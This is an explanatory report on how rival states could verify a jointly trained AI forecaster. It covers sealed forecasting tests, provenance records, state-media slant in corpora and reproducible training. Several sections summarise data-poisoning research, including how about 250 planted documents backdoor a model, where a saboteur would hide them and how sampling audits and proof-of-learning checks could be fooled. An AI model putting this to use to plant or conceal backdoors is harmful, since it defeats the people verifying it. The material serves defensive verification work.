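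The States also want to know what a treaty would change, which calls for a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of one event if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If A and B would sign a treaty mainly after a frightening near miss, blackouts might be more common in futures with a treaty than in those without, even if the treaty prevents some. The Institute is studying the difference between conditional probability and causal effect with Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure what that decision caused, which they cannot do with the world economy or a power grid.

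### Do good short-range forecasters judge rare dangers well?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spend months forecasting disasters and trying to change one another's minds. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, and the debate barely narrowed that gap.

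By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved for the Institute to score them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the record gave no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

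In a follow-up study, the Institute brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven worried about it. The two groups remained far apart on the risk this century. One of the sceptics later wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the sceptics still considered a risk of 0.1% to 1% frighteningly high, and that the two groups were surprisingly close over 1,000 years. Their dispute was therefore partly about timing. A and B could likewise disagree about a two-year forecast even if they agreed on the eventual danger.

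One study has examined forecasts made 25 years ahead, but the forecasters were people, not AI systems. Alexander's reaction to two AI forecasts suggests that a good short-range record may count for little when the subject is unfamiliar. He asked two leading AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who had just praised these systems and whose political allies were working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. State A's leaders could dismiss an unwelcome forecast of 20% for the same reason.

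### How many questions it takes to expose a bad 2%

The States could try to settle the matter by counting how many of the forecast events happen. Suppose the forecaster has given 2% to each of a set of unrelated events, and B suspects that it is overconfident, meaning that such events happen more than 2% of the time. B wants a test that would wrongly accuse a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time and catch an overconfident one at least 80% of the time. B can then calculate how many questions it needs from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of events in a set of independent questions.

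| How often the "2%" events really happen | Questions needed | Events expected if 2% is right | Events that would show overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 0.3 | 2 or more |
| 10% | 54 | 1.1 | 4 or more |
| 4% | 424 | 8.5 | 14 or more |
| 3% | about 1,500 | about 30 | about 40 or more |

Large forecasting errors take fewer questions to detect than small ones. In the running example, the treaty is worth signing for A once the probability of a blackout passes 10%, so 54 questions could be enough to detect an error that would change A's decision. The spring Metaculus tournament had only 297 questions in total. Even if the forecast had been 2% on all of them, they would have been too few to show that the right probability was 4%.

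These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and large world events seldom are. A single war can move oil prices, elections and cyberattacks together. Shulman's remark that there is only one history applies to testing as well as to training. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions give about as much information on the overall rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions about AI incidents over the same two years would give about as much information as ten independent ones, which is too few even for the first row of the table.

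B could get more independent questions by mixing subjects, but a forecaster calibrated on unlikely election results might still be badly wrong about AI agents. A compromise would be to ask about smaller events related to the blackout, such as whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment this quarter, or whether a cyberattack will cut power anywhere for an hour. These events are more frequent, so forecasting errors would show up sooner. The States would still have to agree on how the small events relate to the large one.

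### A sealed test that both sides could accept

Both States could write the questions themselves, about events that have not happened yet. That would rule out leaked answers, and B would not have to trust A's choice of questions.

The two governments would first agree on how to word and settle the questions, and exclude any event that either government could bring about or whose official source it could silence. Each government would then write several hundred questions in private, add a long random string to the file and publish the file's hash, which commits it to those questions. The random string prevents the other government from checking guesses at the questions against the hash.

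Next the States would freeze the forecaster by recording the hashes of its weights and software. They would open the question files only after that, so A could not tune the model to them. To stop either side from filling the test with questions that favor it, they could draw a random sample from each file. Each side would commit in advance to a secret random number, and the sum of the two numbers would determine the draw. Neither side could steer the draw as long as both numbers stayed secret until both sides had committed.

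The forecaster would answer all the chosen questions at once, without human help. Metaculus already bans human intervention in its bot tournaments, requires bots to post their reasoning and reserves the right to inspect their code. A host outside both governments would keep the forecasts sealed until the questions resolved, since a published forecast could influence events. On the same day, each State's own experts would answer the same questions and seal their forecasts too. B would then learn whether the system forecasts better than B's own experts, without having to extrapolate from forecasts made in 2024.

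After the questions resolved, the States would publish a separate score for each side's questions, so B could ignore the score for A's. They would also count how many of the events given a 2% chance had happened, because the average Brier score would hide errors in those forecasts.

Organisers elsewhere already use parts of this design. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers run the code on unreleased records and compute a Brier score. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave each AI system one attempt at each of ten research problems in mathematics whose authors had kept the solutions private. Referees graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and the organisers published the logs.

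The question files must stay sealed until the last question resolves. In December 2026, Zvi reported in the AI newsletter *AI #197* that US security agencies and eight large technology companies had urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Hashes are less vulnerable to such attacks than the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, which is a reason to commit to questions with hashes and keep the files offline. Opening the files also reveals what a government is worried about. Each State could obscure this by adding questions it does not care about, but that would make the test longer.

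The time needed for testing is a harder problem. A test on six-month questions takes six months, and State A may have built a better model by then. The States cannot reuse the old questions, because the new model's training data may include the answers. Each new version therefore needs fresh questions and another wait. ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks, and the States could do the same, so that some questions are always about to resolve. But they would still wait two years for a new model's first score on two-year questions.

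## Agreeing on the training data and proving where it came from

Forecasts about events two years away can't be scored for two years, so in the meantime State B would want to know what data the forecaster was trained on. The two States would have to agree on a corpus, and State A would have to prove that it used that corpus unchanged. Proving this mostly requires careful record-keeping. Agreeing on the corpus is harder, because much of the text on the internet already reflects some government's views and each State has information it will not show the other.

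### What a provenance record would hold

The record would begin with an entry for every document, giving its publisher or web address, its publication date, the date A copied it, and its hash. B's analysts could fetch some of the same documents and compare hashes. The adverts or layout of a web page often change between visits, which would change its hash, so A would also have to keep the original copy, the cleaned text and the cleaning program.

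Developers throw away much of what they collect, such as spam and duplicates, so A would record every filter's code and list what it removed. Some filters are political. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered Russian-language text to reduce state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the official position, for instance on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on such subjects mostly give one side. They also cite Latvia's media regulator, which has restricted web domains that it links to Russian state media. If a joint corpus excluded those domains, Russia would probably object that another government had chosen them.

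Chinese developers filter for political reasons too. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) quote a regulator's account that the company BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" after a 2025 campaign. A full record of filters would at least let A and B identify the ones they disagree on.

The record also has to give the order of the documents, because the same documents in a different order produce different weights. B would need the exact order to repeat the training. Order can also affect the model's abilities. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family of models, reports that adding a specialised mix of documents late in training significantly improved results on many tests.

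After the main training, people or other AI models rate the model's answers, and the developers train it further towards the answers that scored well. A would record the questions, answers, ratings and raters' instructions. If an AI model did the rating, B would need that model's hash and might also ask for its training record, since a rater that favoured low estimates of AI risk would lead the forecaster to give them.

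### What a list of hashes proves

A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of ten billion documents would take up about 320 gigabytes and fit on one disk. Before training, A could compute a single hash of the whole list of hashes and publish it. If A later swapped, added or dropped even one document, the list would no longer produce the published hash, and B would notice.

A could build that single hash in rounds, joining the document hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash remained. Ten billion documents would take 34 rounds. A could then prove that a document was in the corpus by showing B the document and 34 other hashes, from which B could recompute the published one. This would help if B wanted to check for a certain report on grid failures and A wanted to keep the rest of the corpus private.

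The proof covers only the exact file. If A had altered one number in the report before listing it, the altered version would have a valid hash of its own. B also can't tell from a hash who wrote a document or whether it is true, and the published list proves only that the document existed when the list was published. A could write a reassuring engineering study in 2026, date it 2019 and list it like any other. To catch this, B would have to ask the supposed publisher or find an independent copy from the time. B also can't tell from the list whether A trained on those documents and no others. It could confirm that only by repeating the training.

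### State media in the corpus

A training corpus can favour one government even if every document is genuine and its origin is perfectly recorded. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for text that the Chinese state wrote or selected in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from web pages. It compares the corpus's 189 million Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named.

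The source entries in a provenance record would have shown little of this, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site and the rest had reached the corpus through other websites. B would have to compare the texts themselves with a reference collection, such as the 118 million state-media articles in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The collection labels outlets by type but does not rate whether the articles are true. A and B could use it to count how much of each government's output was in the corpus, and then bargain over the shares.

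To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random selection from CulturaX. They then questioned the model in Chinese about China's leaders and political system. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but less so, which means the scripted text had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. However, this version of Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, so a few thousand articles may have changed it more than they would change a commercial model. The researchers could not check this because companies don't publish their training data.

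Commercial models showed a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, against about half the time for questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in its own language rather than in English.

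Solomon Messing, one of the team, repeated this test on newer models across 38 countries. He reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government slant, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Good Authority, a political science site, shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Comparing countries cannot prove that press freedom causes the difference, since countries with a free press differ from others in many other ways. The test also relied on an AI model to judge which answers were more favourable.

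Since the language of a question changes the answer, A and B could ask the forecaster the blackout question in both their languages and investigate any gap. But a small gap would not prove that the corpus was balanced. Waight and colleagues point out that a developer could remove the difference by translating every question behind the scenes, without removing the influence on the model.

### Comparing American and Chinese models

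Other studies compare finished models, whose slant may come from the training data, later feedback or the law the developer must obey. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, NIST, carried out the most prominent comparison in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. According to iHLS, a homeland-security news site, the political part had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December and covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

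Pan and Xu measured how often models refused to answer. In *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025), Huang, Lin and colleagues removed names, places and dates from questions drawn from the news, then looked for slant in the answers.

| Study | Models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on DeepSeek | Three DeepSeek, four American | 190 on Chinese history and politics | DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives |
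| NIST on Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi, with four others for comparison | A larger set, so the scores are not comparable with the DeepSeek report | Kimi agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| Pan and Xu | Four Chinese, five from elsewhere | 145 on Chinese politics, each asked 100 times | In Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time and the others 0% to 2.8% |
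| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high | 1,200 on general subjects, in three versions | Propaganda in 6.83% of DeepSeek's answers and 4.83% of OpenAI's in Simplified Chinese; 0.08% and 0.17% in English |

China could object that its rival judged DeepSeek. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. CAISI also counted only Chinese government narratives, so a model would not have been marked down for repeating misleading claims from Washington. In a joint test, A and B could avoid this bias if each listed the other's doubtful claims. The DeepSeek result is still informative. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using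 the company's online service, so the slant it found came from the models rather than from filters the company adds.

Pan and Xu drew most of their questions from subjects that the Chinese government censors, so they were bound to find some gap. But the Chinese models refused much less often on the 30 less sensitive topics they included. The model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question, which suggests that the corpus was not the main cause. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to screen out forbidden content and retrain models that produce it. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least of the Chinese models, though Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins might also explain this. If the rules are the cause, much of the slant enters through filters and feedback after the main training, and B would miss it by inspecting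 only the corpus.

Huang and colleagues looked for slant, which a reader might not notice as easily as a refusal, and found small differences. GPT-4o flagged 82 of DeepSeek's 1,200 answers in Simplified Chinese and 58 of those from another OpenAI model. The one person who checked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of the flags on DeepSeek's answers. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, so a Chinese official could make the same complaint about them as about CAISI.

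The studies also conflict over language. Huang and colleagues and CAISI both found more slant when they asked questions in Chinese. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, found that Chinese models did worse in English, with a gap of 40 percentage points for DeepSeek. The paper suggests that developers may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. B would therefore need to test the forecaster in every language either government uses.

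Political slant can spread to other subjects, so it could affect the blackout question even though that question is not about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* covers questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Slant is also difficult to remove. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese base models struggled to get rid of the official line. A and B could not safely start from either country's existing model and rely on later feedback to make it neutral.

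None of these studies had a model estimate a probability. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, comes closer to the subject of treaty talks. It tested DeepSeek on over 400 crisis scenarios and found that the model's preferences resembled those of models that earlier research had found prone to escalation. But it measured preferences rather than forecasts, so nobody knows how much national slant would change an estimate of blackout risk.

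A and B could measure this by adapting the Llama experiment. They would continue training a copy of the forecaster on a disputed set of documents, then compare its answer to the blackout question with the original's. They would have little reason to argue over the documents if the forecast moved from 5% to 6%, but good reason to discuss them if it moved from 2% to 20%.

### A few hundred planted documents

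State media in a corpus runs to millions of documents, and a saboteur may need only a few hundred to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million weights on 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into every size of model, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's corpus. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold.

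Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. If a fixed number of planted documents is enough, a larger corpus only makes them harder to find.

Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors with simple effects, such as making the model write gibberish. A backdoor that changed a probability by a believable amount might take more documents. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the feedback stage of a realistic project, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. Their models were almost certainly far smaller than the best models of 2026.

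Still, 250 is a sensible number for B to plan around, and B can't rely on sampling to find so few planted documents. Suppose the corpus has ten billion documents and B's analysts read one million at random. Each document has a 0.000000025 chance (250 in ten billion) of being planted, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000000025)^1,000,000, or about 2.5%. At a minute per document, the reading would take one person about eight working years. For a 95% chance of drawing a planted document, the analysts would have to read 120 million documents, which is about a thousand years of work, and they might not recognise the planted one.

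Inspection therefore has to be automated and cover every document. A program that scanned all ten billion and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would leave the analysts with about a million documents, as many as in the random sample, but these would include every planted document the program had recognised. Each State could write its own program and run it on the same files, though neither could be sure of recognising a false report that read like ordinary news. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learnt a hidden response that never appeared in its corpus, so B would still need to search the finished model for such responses.

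The States could also let each other strike out documents without giving reasons. This would make planting harder, since A could not tell which of its documents would survive, and a forecaster can spare a small fraction of ten billion documents. But a State allowed to remove 1% of the corpus could strike out 100 million documents, probably enough to delete everything on grid failures, so the States would need a separate limit for each subject.

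### What full disclosure looks like

Some developers already publish most of what a provenance record requires. The first *OLMo* (2024) release included the training code, more than 500 copies of the weights saved during training, and tools that show which data the model used at each step. *Dolma* (2024) documents how the developers chose and cleaned the training corpus, three trillion tokens of English web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopaedias. With OLMo 2, they named the data for each stage of training separately and released the training logs.

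*Olmo 3* (2025) extends this to what its developers call the model flow, meaning every stage, saved copy, piece of data and software dependency behind the model. They say that users can trace the model's reasoning back to its original training data. If a forecast from such a model relied on the claim that grid operators usually contain an attack within hours, B's analysts could look for the documents behind that claim. A similar passage would give them a lead to investigate, but would not prove that it caused the answer.

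*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a comparable European project, an "open and compliant" model for many languages. The model comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, and two of its advisers work at Vischer, a law firm. *Olmo 3* lists Apertus and Marin alongside its own family as fully open models. A and B could copy this approach, though both would want a say in the mix of languages, and the State with less text online would probably ask for a larger share than its language has on the web.

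Disclosing the training data means accepting a less capable model. The OLMo 2 paper describes its models as competitive with some commercial ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were old or small by the standards of the time. *Olmo 3* claims to lead only among fully open base models. Since stronger models forecast better, a forecaster whose training data B can read in full would probably be less accurate than one that A built in secret.

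### What rivals cannot disclose

A fully public corpus leaves out intelligence reporting, because a single report can reveal who supplied it or which system a spy agency has entered. It also leaves out much copyrighted text. A company may have the right to train on a newspaper's archive but not to share copies, and a company that trained on books without permission would give the publishers evidence for a lawsuit by releasing them. A could partly solve the copyright problem by listing each work's title and hash, so that B could buy its own copy and check it against the hash.

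Personal data is harder to handle because people may have the right to have it deleted. If someone uses that right to withdraw a medical record, A must remove it from the corpus, and the published hash will no longer match what A holds. A would have to log the deletion and issue a new list, although the finished model might still contain traces of the record. Anyone who hashes every likely combination can also recover short entries, such as a name and phone number, from their hashes. Adding a random string to each document before hashing it, as with the sealed question files, would prevent this, but B could then check a document only if A disclosed its string.

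A and B could therefore train the shared forecaster on a public corpus and each keep a copy of the weights. The official forecast would come from the unchanged model and an agreed file of evidence. Each State could privately give its own copy secret reports along with the question, or train it further on them. Supplying the reports with the question is safer, because the weights stay the same and analysts can remove a report to see how much it changed the forecast.

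Suppose the official forecast is 20%, but A's private copy, which also uses A's classified reports on its grid defences, gives 6%. In the running example, A should sign only if the forecast is above 10%, so it would refuse the treaty without being able to say why. B would probably see this as bad faith. A could declassify some of the reports and ask B to add them to the agreed evidence, but B would suspect A of choosing the reassuring ones.

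A State that trained its copy further on its own secrets might also mislead itself. The Llama model changed its answers after training on 6,400 articles from one government. A few thousand reports from A's own ministries could likewise teach the private copy what those ministries already believe, and A's leaders might mistake its answers for independent confirmation of those beliefs.

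## Repeating the training run to confirm the weights

To rule out undeclared training data, State B would have to repeat the training and check that the hash of the resulting weights matches State A's. With ordinary training, the hashes usually differ even when both states are honest, because repeating the same recipe gives slightly different weights.

### Why honest runs end in different weights

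Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the usual high-precision format, a computer keeps about 16 significant digits. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20, the 0.1 is too small to register, and subtracting 10^20 leaves 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the right answer:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

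Training a model takes an enormous number of long sums, which AI chips split into parts, compute in parallel and then combine. Another type of chip, or a different number of the same chips, splits the sums differently and rounds differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add that chips fetch data from memory at different speeds, which also changes the order of the additions.

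*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons a repeated run can produce different weights. Some chips multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Apple's chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, and NVIDIA's normally do not. The same seed (the number that sets a random-number generator's sequence) produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. Changing the number of machines can also change the order in which documents reach the model. A software library may select among several routines for the same operation, and a new version may select differently.

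The resulting gaps can be large. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained the same model once on AMD chips and once on NVIDIA chips, using each maker's usual software. Both runs had the same starting weights and text, but their losses (the model's error in predicting text) differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the typical gap was about 1% and the largest was 20%. If B saw a gap like that, it could not tell whether rounding or a few hundred undeclared documents had caused it.

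### What identical weights cost in speed

To get identical weights, the States would have to fix the random numbers, the order of the documents, and every choice that affects rounding. They would also need to define "reproducible". AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for engineers, calls a run reproducible if the same seed gives the same result on the same hardware and software. Donaghy and colleagues use the word only for results that match bit for bit across different hardware. If the States promised "reproducible training" in a treaty without specifying which definition applied, A could comply with a run that only A's machines could repeat.

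Making a training run repeatable on an unchanged set-up slows it only slightly. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software. Matching results across different chips has slowed training much more. Gensyn, a company that works on sharing AI computing among strangers' machines, built a library called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), RepOps slowed a one-billion-weight model by about 60%. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, then used RepOps to train OPEN-1B from start to finish, and the run was five to seven times slower than a well-tuned conventional version.

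CertiSum reduces the overhead by avoiding rounding. It stores the numbers it multiplies in a 4-bit format, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale and each number can take only a few values. The products are therefore whole multiples of a common unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2^24 units (about 17 million), an ordinary 32-bit sum never rounds, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. CertiSum checks this condition with little computation and recomputes the sum exactly wherever the check fails, and it computes some of the hardest sums exactly from the start. An eight-billion-weight model trained this way had bit-identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps.

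| Work | What the researchers trained | Hardware covered | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues (2024) | 117 million weights, one pass over 1.1 million tokens | Three NVIDIA models | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues (2025) | One billion weights, speed test | NVIDIA chips | About 1.6 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues (2026) | 1.6 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | NVIDIA and Apple chips, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
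| Rhyner and colleagues (2026) | Eight billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA chips | 1.1 to 1.6 times on larger inputs |

The slowdowns are not strictly comparable, since each team chose its own baseline. CertiSum's slowdown was measured against a fast 4-bit method, and on larger inputs CertiSum was no slower than ordinary 16-bit training. But the cross-vendor run covered only about 800,000 tokens on at most four chips, while OPEN-1B's training used nearly 500,000 times as many tokens. Nobody has shown that CertiSum stays exact and fast over months on thousands of chips.

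Even with identical arithmetic, A must not choose the random seed. In OPEN-1B, one seed determines the starting weights and the order of every document. A could train several small models with different seeds, see which gave the lowest blackout forecasts and use that seed for the real run, and B's rerun would still match perfectly. The States could prevent this by fixing the rest of the recipe and then drawing the seed jointly, as in the draw of test questions. They would also have to write down rules for accidents. The OPEN-1B team's software skipped five steps each time training became unstable, which happened twice, so a rerun would have to skip the same ten steps.

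### Rerunning everything

OPEN-1B is the most complete example of a training run that outsiders can repeat. Its developers published the corpus, the training code, a saved copy of the model every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can load a saved copy, replay a step and check that the hash matches the published one. A single chip can do this by running one after another the calculations that 48 chips originally ran at once.

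Judging by the speeds the team reports, one of the NVIDIA H100 chips it used would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. The team therefore proposes that many auditors each replay some of the steps. They would have to divide the steps among themselves, because picking at random would take roughly 960,000 replays to cover all 80,957. Since each segment starts from a saved copy, B could also run hundreds of segments at once, which would shorten the wait without reducing the total computing.

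The developers tested the method on their own training run, which engineering problems stopped several times. After each restart, they checked that the repeated steps produced the same hashes. This is weaker evidence than a complete rerun by outsiders would provide. RepOps is also proprietary, so B would want to read the code or write its own version before relying on it.

A full rerun detects any undeclared document, however small its effect. But it requires B to have the whole corpus, the code and enough chips, and it cannot reveal a backdoor already in the agreed corpus.

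### Rerunning a sample

B could save computing by checking only part of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which the trainer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some pairs of consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to the saved one. The trainer only has to change its record-keeping, but the records can be large. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, saving the weights takes 2.78 gigabytes per step.

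Jia and colleagues designed the method for disputes over stolen models and for checking work done on hired computers. They assumed a cheater who wants credit for training without doing the computing, and they argue that faking the records takes at least as much computing as honest training. State A would have a different motive. It would willingly do the whole training run if it could secretly insert something into the model.

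Chips round differently, so the verifier can only require the repeated run to produce weights close to the recorded ones, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of records that pass the check even though they contain at least one update that honest training could not have produced. Arun and colleagues add that verifiers check the segments in which the weights changed most. A careful saboteur would therefore keep its changes small.

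Proof-of-training-data, a later method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, avoids rerunning the training. The trainer again hands over saved copies and the list of data. The verifier then tests whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the documents the model supposedly just read, since a model tends to remember recent text for a while. This takes little compute because the verifier only has to run the model. But Srivastava and colleagues note that models may not always remember recent text, and that the method covers only training on fixed examples. A bigger problem for B is that the method can show that the model read the listed documents, but 250 unlisted ones among billions would barely affect the result.

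Bit-identical training removes the tolerance, so a single wrong digit in a segment that B reruns proves a mismatch. But B may not rerun a segment that A altered. Suppose A cuts the run into 1,000 segments and publishes the hash of the model at every boundary. The States then draw 50 segments at random, and B reruns them. If A altered one segment, B has a 5% chance of catching it. If A altered ten, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 40%. To be 95% sure of catching a single altered segment, B would have to rerun 950 segments.

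A would probably need to tamper with only one segment. In a run the size of OPEN-1B's, each of the 1,000 segments would contain about 300,000 documents, so the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit easily. A would probably put them near the end, because further clean training weakened one of those backdoors. B could always rerun the last 50 segments, but A would expect that and move the documents earlier. Sampling is good at exposing large cheats, such as a second corpus used throughout the run. Even a 5% risk of being caught might deter a State that expects to need B's trust again, but B needs the full rerun to reliably detect a backdoor planted in one segment.

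### Finding the first step on which two runs differ

If B reruns everything and gets a different hash, A can say that B made the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues adapted a method for settling such disputes. They call it optimistic because nobody checks the trainer unless somebody suspects it. The auditor receives the data, the settings, the random numbers and the trainer's hashes, then repeats the whole run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare their hashes from halfway through. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first. The two sides keep halving the disputed part until one segment is left, which takes about ten comparisons for a run of 1,000 segments. A judge then repeats only that segment.

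To get the same results on different chips, the trainer computes with extra digits and rounds back after each operation. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers that one chip would round it up and another down. The trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. This method worked across three types of NVIDIA chip for an image classifier and GPT-2, both tiny by current standards, but the tests have not covered training spread over many machines. A dishonest trainer could also try different rounding choices and keep the model it liked best, though Srivastava and colleagues think this could not plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer would still have to use the agreed data.

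Verde narrows the dispute further. After finding the first step where their results differ, the two sides compare hashes for each operation within it, and the referee repeats one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. That takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The trainers must redo some work to produce the finer hashes, but if they save 20 copies of the model at each stage of the search, they redo less than 6% of the run.

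The referee is guaranteed to accept the right result if at least one of the trainers is honest. A commercial customer can only hope that one is, but A and B each know whether their own run was honest, and the disputed operation is small enough for either to check on any computer it trusts. The referee mainly serves to convince everyone else. The method also protects A if B fakes a mismatch to discredit a forecast it dislikes.

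A mismatch can happen without anyone cheating. In *OpGuard*, which describes a tool for finding errors in large training runs, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues warn that bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt the arithmetic and go unnoticed until much later. If the first difference is a single corrupted number that A's own chips don't reproduce, a fault is more likely than cheating. The States could save time by training in parallel and comparing hashes every few hours. A fault would then set them back by hours, and A would have to commit to each stage before seeing how the model turned out.

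A mathematical proof from A that it trained the model correctly cannot replace repeating the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved. Proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a network of 125 million weights.

### When A and B own different chips

Most of these methods assume that the parties can get similar hardware, but a rival may not be able to. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a State B in China's position might have to rerun A's training on chips its own companies designed.

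Both sides could use arithmetic that every chip can reproduce. RepOps does this by adopting the behaviour of the least capable hardware. For example, it makes NVIDIA's chips treat tiny numbers as zero because Apple's do. Much of the slowdown would fall on A, whose better chips would run well below their normal speed. Exact sums avoid this, because an exact sum has only one right answer. CertiSum could in principle extend to B's chips, but someone would have to write and test the routines for them, and Rhyner and colleagues have tested it only on AMD's and NVIDIA's chips.

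B could instead imitate A's chips in software. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and order their sums in matrix multiplication, and reproduced the results exactly on an ordinary processor. A could then train at full speed, and B would do the extra work. Ordinary processors are much slower than AI chips at this arithmetic, so B could replay a disputed operation but probably not an entire large run. Each new chip would also need its own study.

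The States could also share a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider having a verifier rerun part of a rival's declared work in a centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They call such a centre "a tall order". Sharing a centre would remove the difference in chips, but B would be relying on hardware that A's companies might have designed. Matching results from two makers' chips are better evidence, because both chips would need the same hidden flaw to give the same wrong answer.

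### When the model learns from its own answers

The later stage of training, which pushes the model towards its higher-scoring answers, is harder to repeat because the model generates part of its own training data. If one word of an answer changes, the rest of the answer can change too, which can alter its score and every later version of the weights.
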